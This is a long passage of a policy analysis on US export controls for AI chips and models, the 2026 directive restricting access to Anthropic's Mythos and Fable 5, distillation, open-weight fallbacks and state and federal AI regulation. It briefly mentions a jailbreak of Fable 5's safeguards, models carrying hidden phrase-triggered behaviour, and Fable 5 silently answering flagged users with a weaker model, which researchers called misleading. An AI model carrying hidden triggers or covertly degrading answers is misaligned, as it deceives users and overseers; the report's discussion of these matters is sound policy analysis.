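The estimates for revenue and jobs may also be somewhat high. They leave out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing wasn't the one that hurt the supplier's share price most, which tilts the sample toward suppliers that were hurt. Crosignani and colleagues say including those cases gives similar but less precise results. The company accounts end in 2022, so they cover almost none of the period since the broad controls on AI chips began. The $130 billion is less than 3 percent of Nvidia's $4.5 trillion market value in November 2025.

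A loss to companies isn't necessarily a loss to the country. Crosignani and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could make the United States better off, and another in which a dominant country may rationally accept some damage to its own firms. Neither model shows that the benefits of the actual controls outweighed the harm.

CEPA also describes a study which found that controls on dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses) between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology companies to produce "more high-quality innovations". We would expect this if controls strengthen competitors. But those companies could mostly buy their equipment from other countries, while today's Chinese chip designers can't get EUV machines from anyone.

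### Competitors and software developers

The industry's argument is stronger when applied to competitors, because extra money matters more to a small company than to Nvidia. Sales of $10 billion would be less than a tenth of Nvidia's sales in one quarter, but would transform a chip designer like Cambricon, one of Huawei's Chinese rivals. Investors seemed to agree. The day after Nvidia warned in August 2025 that it might lose the Chinese data center market for good, Cambricon's shares rose by 15.7 percent and SMIC's by 10.4 percent, according to Fortune (2025). One day of trading is weak evidence, but it makes sense that the shares rose.

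Chinese chipmakers can't yet take over much of the business Nvidia lost. Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so Nvidia's sales in China would mostly add to the country's compute rather than replace Huawei's sales. But the controls let Huawei charge more, and the lost market will become much more valuable to Huawei once it can get enough memory and good processors.

The argument about software developers is the hardest to test. Nvidia says in its annual report that its platform becomes more valuable to customers as the number of developers and installed chips grows. Each programmer who writes for CUDA, Nvidia's software system, adds tools and fixes that others can use, so a country whose programmers wrote for a different system would improve that system instead. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) points out that AMD sold similar hardware for years and still lost the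 AI market, because labs had written their programs for Nvidia's hardware and trained their students on it.

That history can support either side. Developers are hard to move, so they won't leave CUDA quickly, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips suggests. But once they have moved, they will be just as hard to win back. Smuggled and rented chips also keep many Chinese programmers on Nvidia's system, so better enforcement would probably make them leave sooner.

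Huang also claims that whoever wins China is positioned to lead the world, but that would take more than Chinese programmers. Foreign customers would need to be able to buy Chinese chips, and Huawei has none to spare. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free programming framework that can run on several makers' chips. Google trains its leading models on its own chips, and it did not have to win China first. The danger to Nvidia's platform is real, but it will grow slowly, and export controls are only one of its causes.

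### The satellite precedent

Opponents of export controls often cite US limits on satellite exports. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed shortly after launch. Engineers from American companies helped investigate the failure, and US officials concluded that the engineers' advice could also have helped China improve its missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites and their parts to the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and military equipment, effective March 1999. American manufacturers then needed a State Department license to sell a satellite even to Canada or Britain, and often just to discuss its design with a foreign customer.

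American satellite makers lost a large share of the market, though estimates of the loss differ. One widely quoted estimate is that the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. Another is that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008. The first estimate starts four years before the law changed, so the law can't explain all of that decline.

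European companies took advantage of the rules. The French manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space offered an "ITAR-free" satellite, marketed as avoiding the American arms regulations of that name, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets. It stopped selling the satellite in 2013, after it turned out that an American supplier had wrongly certified some parts as free of the controls.

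American satellite makers had other problems at the same time. Iridium, a satellite telephone company, went bankrupt in August 1999, and the telecommunications crash soon after eliminated many planned orders. European manufacturers merged into larger groups with government support. The world ordered only about twenty large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change market shares a lot. A 2007 US government survey of the space industry estimated that the controls cost it only about $600 million a year in lost sales. The controls almost certainly hurt American manufacturers, but nobody has shown that they caused most of the decline.

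In 2012 the State and Defense Departments advised Congress that most commercial communications satellites could safely be taken off the munitions list. Congress allowed the change in January 2013, and new rules in 2014 moved most of these satellites to the Commerce Department's more flexible export controls but kept the ban on exports to China. American companies dominate the space industry again, but mainly because SpaceX made launches much cheaper, so their recovery is weak evidence of the reform's effect.

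The satellite controls are a better argument against broad controls than against controls on China. They burdened sales to friendly countries, which could buy a similar product in France, while demand was collapsing. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have repeated part of that mistake by capping chip sales to most of the world. No foreign company can match Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia can't make them fast enough to meet demand, so controls aimed at China should cost much less. They would start to resemble the satellite controls if a good Chinese alternative appeared, or if licensing for sales to Malaysia and Brazil became slow enough to drive away ordinary customers.

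### Sell widely or deny

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes to sell American AI to every country willing to join an American alliance, and says that failing to meet this demand "would be an unforced error". An executive order issued the same day created the American AI Exports Program to export "full-stack American AI technology packages". Groups of companies combine chips, data center equipment, models, security and applications into packages for particular countries. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and the government can then help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The buyer gets a working system without having to assemble it, and will find it inconvenient to switch to Chinese parts later.

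The Action Plan supports selling to allies while denying advanced compute to adversaries, including China. These goals are compatible because the packages sold to allies still have to comply with export controls. The main dispute is over sales to China, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended in July 2025 by saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

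In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, The Steady State and Jenkins (2026) argue for denial. (The Steady State is a group of former national security officials, and Bonnie Jenkins was the State Department's senior arms control official under President Biden.) They accept that controls cost companies money but think the government should tolerate those losses to protect its strategic advantages. In their experience, companies always complain about export rules, whether or not the rules are sensible. They warn that allies will take American requests for matching controls less seriously if Washington relaxes its own for commercial reasons. The government's share of the proceeds from chip sales to China makes this worse by giving Washington a financial interest in sales it is supposed to restrict.

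Much of this dispute is factual. Lutnick's approach works only if Chinese companies that can buy American chips will buy fewer Chinese ones, and if Beijing lets them stay dependent. Beijing's behavior suggests it won't, since it was funding a domestic chip industry years before the controls and has steered companies away from Nvidia even when Washington allowed sales. Chinese labs do prefer Nvidia, though, and forcing them onto worse chips slows their progress. The two sides also disagree about timing. If the next two or three years will settle who leads in AI, extra compute for China now is dangerous and lost market share in 2035 hardly matters. If AI spreads slowly, as Ding's theory implies, long-term market share matters more and a temporary shortage in China matters less.

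If Nvidia sold China all of the roughly 890,000 H200 chips that the January rule might allow, at an assumed $30,000 each, it would earn about $27 billion in revenue before the government took its share. If Nvidia spent its usual proportion of that revenue on research, it would fund about $2 billion of work, equal to 8 percent of its research budget. China would get about as much new compute as Huawei can make in 2026. As long as other customers would buy the same production capacity, the gain to American research would be close to zero. The case for selling to China therefore depends on keeping Chinese developers on American software. Nvidia has good reason to want this, but it has not shown that the sales would achieve it.

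## Controlling access to models, and how other countries hedge

Keeping chips from a rival makes it harder for the rival to train its own models but doesn't stop it from using American ones. To stop that, a government has to control access to the finished model. It can restrict who holds the weights, who uses the model over the internet, and who trains another model on its answers. Each of these restrictions can fail. A hacker or an employee can copy the weights, and a developer can publish them. Customers can hide their nationality by using a false account or a reseller. A developer can't tell from a single question whether the customer will read the answer or train a model on it.

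### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a license to send such weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have denied applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Reaching that threshold takes a large data center. It would take 25,000 H100s about four months, with each running at 40 percent of its top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second.

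The control applied only to closed-weight models, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download the better one. But it covered weights produced abroad on American chips. A Swiss company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed a US license to send the weights to its own data center in Germany.

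Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could keep their model weights in most countries if the data center met strict security standards. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) limits how fast data can leave. Any connection fast enough to transfer the whole model out within six months had to be a narrow interface, such as one that only returns answers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so its limit would be about 130 kilobytes a second. An ordinary office connection is many times faster, while a single user reading a model's answers receives perhaps 200 bytes a second.

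These security standards were probably the most useful part of the control, because frontier labs weren't trying to sell their weights to China and anyone stealing them wouldn't have applied for a license. But the standards had little effect, because the Trump administration didn't enforce the rule. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, confirmed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in force in May 2026. The formal repeal in November also removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster.

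The Diffusion Rule deliberately did not restrict remote access to models. It said that offering a model through a programming interface (API), the usual way for other companies' software to use it, was "not prohibited". But in June 2026 the government restricted access to two models whose weights had stayed with their developer.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. It gave the model only to selected companies, so that they could repair their systems first. On 9 June it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards that passed questions about hacking and other dangerous subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Stimson Center, *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, 2026).

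Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

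The letter didn't explain the danger. According to the Stimson Center, Amazon had alerted senior White House officials that day to a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The fear was that a jailbreak would give users the model's full hacking abilities, including writing working attack code. Another report said officials also worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cautions that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

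Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the case for a shutdown. The company had seen the technique find a few minor, already known flaws in a demonstration, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a standard that required this would stop every new release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

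On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It didn't mention Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. It was somewhat less useful to customers than before because, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026), it now handed some routine coding and debugging tasks to Opus 4.8.

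Whether the government overreacted depends partly on what it should have compared the model with. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what an enemy could already do with other models and restricting it because it has any dangerous ability. The Diffusion Rule took the first approach when it exempted models weaker than the best open-weight one. Anthropic's defense took the same approach. The argument for the second approach is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The second approach is also easier to administer, because officials don't have to know what every other model can do. But most frontier models have some dangerous ability, so this approach could justify restricting nearly all of them.

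On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better argument about this jailbreak. That evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, though, and the government never published its own.

### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The department often sends such letters to chip and equipment makers about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

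Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require licenses when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground obviously justifies cutting off a user in Canada.

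Both also require something to have been exported. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The government's theory was that letting someone use a model over the internet releases it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch of the rule, since a user sends text, gets text back and never sees the weights or the code. BIS itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release.

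The government would probably reply that a foreign lab can reproduce much of a model by collecting its answers. But a skilled engineer can similarly work back from a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, to its source code, and the rules still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Mayer Brown adds that the theory contradicts BIS's earlier opinions on remote access, and that the Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if BIS already had this power.

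Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a narrower theory that might do better, under which an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But this would not cover whole models, which are what the June letter restricted. BIS could also publish technical criteria and add models that meet them to its control list, as Mayer Brown proposes, so developers would know in advance what needs a license.

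Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether remote access is an export. Judges often dismiss a case once the disputed order is withdrawn, but they can continue if the government seems likely to repeat it. The November rule on rented chips does not raise the question of whether remote access is an export, because it controls shipments rather than remote use.

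### Distillation

A company can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. It writes many questions, for instance about repairing faulty code, and collects the stronger model's answers. It throws out the answers that fail a test and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. Worked solutions teach the weaker model more than a bare "right" or "wrong" would, because they show each step. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is controversial.

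OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic could identify the campaigns only by finding patterns across many accounts. The evidence comes from companies that want protection from these competitors, and outsiders can't see the account records.

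Sixteen million answers would cost only about $240,000 if each were 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the price were $15 per million tokens. But those 16 billion tokens would be about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, so distillation can't replace the expensive first stage of training. It helps with the later stage, in which a model that has already learned a great deal learns to solve problems and use tools. A lab without enough chips for the first stage would gain much less from distillation, so chip controls and limits on distillation partly reinforce each other.

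Developers try to prevent distillation by verifying customers' identities, blocking some countries, limiting the number of requests, hiding the model's full reasoning, and looking for groups of accounts that ask similar questions. Fable 5 originally had a more aggressive defense: when its filters flagged possible distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered and the user wasn't told. The Stimson Center reports that AI researchers objected that this misled honest users and hampered open research, and that Anthropic apologized on 11 June and made the switch visible. A visible switch is fairer, but it shows anyone trying to copy the model which questions set off the filter.

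None of these defenses can stop distillation completely, because a useful answer is also useful training data. They can make it slower and more expensive, and a delay of a few months may be enough if the developer releases a better model in that time.

### The fight over encryption

The United States has tried to control software exports before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, because officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to communicate secretly. For much of the decade American companies could freely export only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in Netscape's web browser in about eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every value was not feasible for the 128-bit keys that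 Americans could use at home.

The strong version spread anyway. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. The government investigated him for three years and brought no charges. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because export rules didn't restrict books. Foreign companies sold strong encryption of their own, and American ones complained of losing customers. The government largely dropped the export restrictions in January 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export versions.

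Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls work badly on software that anyone can copy at almost no cost. This applies to open-weight models, because once a developer has published the weights, an export control can at most discourage law-abiding companies from using them. A ban on publication by American labs wouldn't bind Chinese ones, which now make most of the leading open-weight models. The US government has so far mostly accepted these limits. Park reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that the White House's voluntary review of new models, presented to industry in August 2026, leaves out open-weight models.

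The comparison with encryption fails in other respects. A programmer could write a strong encryption program from a few pages of published mathematics and run it on any home computer. A frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars to train and many expensive chips to run, so a government can still slow the development of the next one by controlling chips. Closed models also differ from encryption programs in that users never receive a copy.

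Delay also matters more in AI than it did in encryption. Export controls held back the use of encryption for years, but the mathematics didn't change much. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, estimates that these models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If he is right, keeping a dangerous closed model from foreigners gives defenders at most six to nine months to repair their systems. Whether that justifies the restriction depends on how many repairs they make, and on whether it also cuts off the people who need to make them.

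### How other countries reacted

Woodward and Rogoyski report that France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, thinks the shutdown damaged American companies' reputation for reliability. He expects many customers to turn to Chinese open-weight models because he doesn't consider Europe a realistic alternative.

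Competitors saw the shutdown as an opportunity to promote their own models. The day after it, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available without regard to borders. Japan's Sakana AI promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes these releases as responses to US policy, but the models could not have been trained in so short a time, so the directive can only have influenced the timing and the advertising.

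Graylin and Rosenwasser also report growing use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The Chinese models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures are weak evidence of the directive's effect because they don't separate the weeks after it from the year and a half before. Also, OpenRouter's customers are developers who change models easily, while many large companies buy directly from one supplier.

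Their claim that a ban on foreigners locks out most of the American labs' engineers is also exaggerated. They cite estimates that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, but many of those people are citizens or permanent residents, whom the June letter didn't cover. The letter did lock out some of Anthropic's staff for two weeks, which was still a bad result for a policy meant to protect an American lead.

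### What a country can build for itself

Almost every country depends on others for the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Sovereign AI Index, published by the think tank CNAS in April 2026, which found that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the compute used to develop and run frontier AI. (Epoch AI's figures for all AI compute add up to about 82 percent.) All 50 top-ranked models came from those two countries. The index also found that about 70 percent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data center to avoid American cloud companies often depends on American chips instead.

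| Country | Main plans | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models, a 5-gigawatt data center campus | US chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | A state-backed company, Humain, with 2.2 gigawatts of data centers planned | US technology and its conditions |
| European Union | Four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each | Imported chips, expensive electricity |
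| India | Models for Indian languages, used in health and education | Foreign chips and capital |
| Japan | Selected domestic models and compute as a fallback | Global supply chains |
| Kenya | Data centers powered by geothermal energy | Foreign partners, platforms and hardware |
| United Kingdom | Twenty times as much public compute by 2030 | American frontier models |

The United Arab Emirates gained access to American technology partly by accepting limits on its cooperation with China. Britain has strong researchers and good testing institutions, but its best-known public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

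Training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion, and a gigawatt data center almost $40 billion. Some of these figures are rough estimates from consultancies. A country would also need researchers who know how to use the equipment, and the leading labs pay them extremely well.

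Catching up with an older model is much cheaper, because better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months. If the leaders spend $1 billion on a model and multiply their spending by 2.4 to 3.5 each year, an equally skilled country with $100 million could build roughly what the leaders had 12 to 14 months earlier (log 10 ÷ log 9.9 to log 10 ÷ log 6.8, in years). On a fixed budget, it would fall about six months further behind every year. In practice it would start further behind, because it would have less experience. By Lambert's estimate, it could download a better model for free.

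### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries to make sure they can always run a good model, even if someone else trained it, rather than train frontier models themselves. They recommend contracts with at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and an open-weight model stored domestically as a fallback. They also recommend that governments and operators of essential services regularly practice switching to the fallback, so that losing a foreign model slows their work rather than stopping it.

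The necessary data centers would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million, and testing models and training the staff to run them costs tens of millions a year. Small countries can share some of these costs, as European ones already do with supercomputers. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn against neglecting ordinary computer security, because they think money spent on it currently protects a country better than the same amount spent on training a model.

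They also propose that governments negotiate for guaranteed access, with published criteria for cutting it off, advance warning and exemptions for allies. This seems the least dependable part of the strategy. A government that believes a model is dangerous is likely to break such a promise, and the June letter took effect the evening it arrived. But even a few weeks' notice would be valuable. Unlike Kenya, the Netherlands and Taiwan could offer something in return, because American companies need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

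The June shutdown may be an exception. It lasted less than three weeks, and Washington has a reason not to repeat it because American labs earn much of their revenue abroad. An 18-day outage removes about 5 percent of a year's use. A company that permanently switched to a model one tenth less useful would lose more than that every year. Keeping a fallback ready is cheap, but giving up the best American models to avoid another shutdown would usually do more harm than the shutdown itself. This does not hold for services such as hospitals and power grids, where even a short interruption could be disastrous.

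The United States may impose other controls on models less publicly. On the same day as the second letter to Anthropic, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Washington had restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Foreign customers who never get a model can't complain of losing access, but they may still fall behind American competitors who have it.

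### Chinese open-weight models as insurance

Open-weight models are the obvious fallback. The best ones are mostly Chinese, and several countries have built on them. For example, the Emirates' K2-Think and Singapore's national model both use Alibaba's Qwen.

Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A server with eight Nvidia chips costs about $400,000, so one installation would cost about $3.2 million and could serve only a limited number of people. A government can afford this, but it would probably buy American chips, which Washington can also withhold. Most companies would instead use K3 through a cloud provider, which could stop offering it.

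Open-weight models are also weaker at the work a country might most need them for. In the July 2026 tests by the British and American governments, K3 tried to write attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. It never took full control, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases. A country that checked its software with K3 would miss flaws that an attacker with a better model could find. But much routine defense, such as sorting through security logs or deciding which repairs to make first, doesn't need the best model.

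Publishing the weights also helps attackers. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and K3 attempted attacks even with its safeguards in place. A developer could also hide a harmful behavior in a model so that it appears only in response to a certain phrase, and nobody has a reliable way to find every such behavior.

Access to future models is less certain than access to present ones. Beijing's draft controls would let it review powerful models before their developers publish them, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November. The US government might interfere as well. In July 2026, after reports that the government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement supporting open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. According to Woodward and Rogoyski,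 OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the opposite case in Washington that week. Both companies sell closed models that compete with free open-weight ones, but their security concerns could still be valid.

The Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies, proposed treating a model that a Chinese company operates differently from Chinese weights that an American company runs on its own machines. A Chinese company can see customers' data and cut off their access only if it operates the model itself. The distinction is sensible, although it doesn't address hidden behavior in the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of any open model they rely on, along with enough chips to run it. Governments could still use those copies after a ban by either country, but without new releases the copies would fall steadily further behind the models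 that attackers use.

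## Do rules at home weaken a country's position?

Opponents of AI regulation argue that rules at home can do as much damage as limits on exports, because safety rules, legal liability, state laws and limits on building or hiring slow a country's own developers while its rivals carry on. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made this case in July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and proposals for federal approval of models, and that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

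The argument needs four premises:

- The rules reduce innovation by the companies they cover.
- The loss is large compared with the country's lead.
- Rival developers face no equal burden.
- The lead is worth more than what the rules protect.

Trump treated the last of these as obvious when he wrote in September that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (quoted in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*, 2026). R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* gives a reason for it, warning that losing to China would endanger "the future of free speech, human rights, and open societies".

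Kimi K3 is weaker evidence than Sacks suggested. No federal law required American labs to get approval for a new model, and Trump's order setting up voluntary reviews was only six weeks old. K3 showed that the American lead was small, but regulation can hardly have shrunk it.

### The fight over state laws

The argument had an early success in California. In August 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

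A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The leading labs were already publishing such practices, as Anthropic pointed out when it endorsed the bill. Their rapid progress since SB 53 took effect is therefore little evidence of what stricter rules would do.

Opponents of state laws also turned to Washington. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the digital rights group EFF opposed because states had responded to new problems faster than Congress. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A White House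 framework of March 2026 calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states shouldn't regulate. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that the framework would let states keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and their control over zoning.

Following fifty different rulebooks does raise a company's costs, but supporters of preemption (overriding state laws with federal ones) tend to overstate how many rules there are. Sacks worried at Davos about "1,200 different AI laws in the states", according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). State legislators introduced roughly that many AI bills in 2025 but adopted about 100 measures, many of them on subjects such as deepfakes. Only a few state laws address catastrophic risks from frontier models,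 chiefly those of California, New York and Illinois.

### The federal bills

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. Developers could give agencies access to a model up to 30 days early, and the head of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualify. The order authorizes no licensing, Hogue-Spears explains in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. In practice, it is less clear whether developers can refuse a government request. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then released it broadly on 9 July. A White House official insisted that the company needed no permission.

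Two days after the order, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than no law.

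In July the sponsors replaced the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which would override only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its tiers:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents |
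| Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual audit |
| Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Give a licensed outside evaluator continuous access |

The Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the department made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court.

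Other proposals go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Those talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

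On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates had reason to expect a strict bill. In June the company had asked that governments have the power to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

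Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would need no license, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of leaving it available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

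Hashim thinks the draft reflects a company trying to protect itself from a government that had already targeted it. Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable protection against arbitrary officials, but that doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research are good. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise the draft.

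### Does regulation reduce innovation?

Some of the best evidence that they do comes from France, where many labor rules, such as the duty to set up a works council, start to apply when a company has 50 employees. A firm with 49 therefore has less reason to develop something that would make it grow. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used tax and patent records to show that the share of firms that patent drops sharply just below the threshold. Firms there also increased their patenting less than other firms did when demand in their export markets rose. Using a model of the economy fitted to these results, the economists estimated that the rules reduce total innovation by about 5.4 percent, about as much as a 2.5 percent tax on profits would. The rules reduced minor improvements but not the most original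 inventions.

Research on the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law of 2018, found larger effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. In an early version of their study of venture investment, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the number of European deals fell by 17.6 percent relative to American ones, and the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent. They measured only the first months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it.

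These findings don't transfer easily to a few very large labs. A French manufacturer might well stop at 49 workers to avoid extra rules, but OpenAI won't stay small to avoid an audit. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users and earned little, so even a modest legal bill could make them unprofitable. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. If compliance cost it $50 million a year, a hypothetical and deliberately high figure, that would be at most about 1.5 percent of its AI spending.

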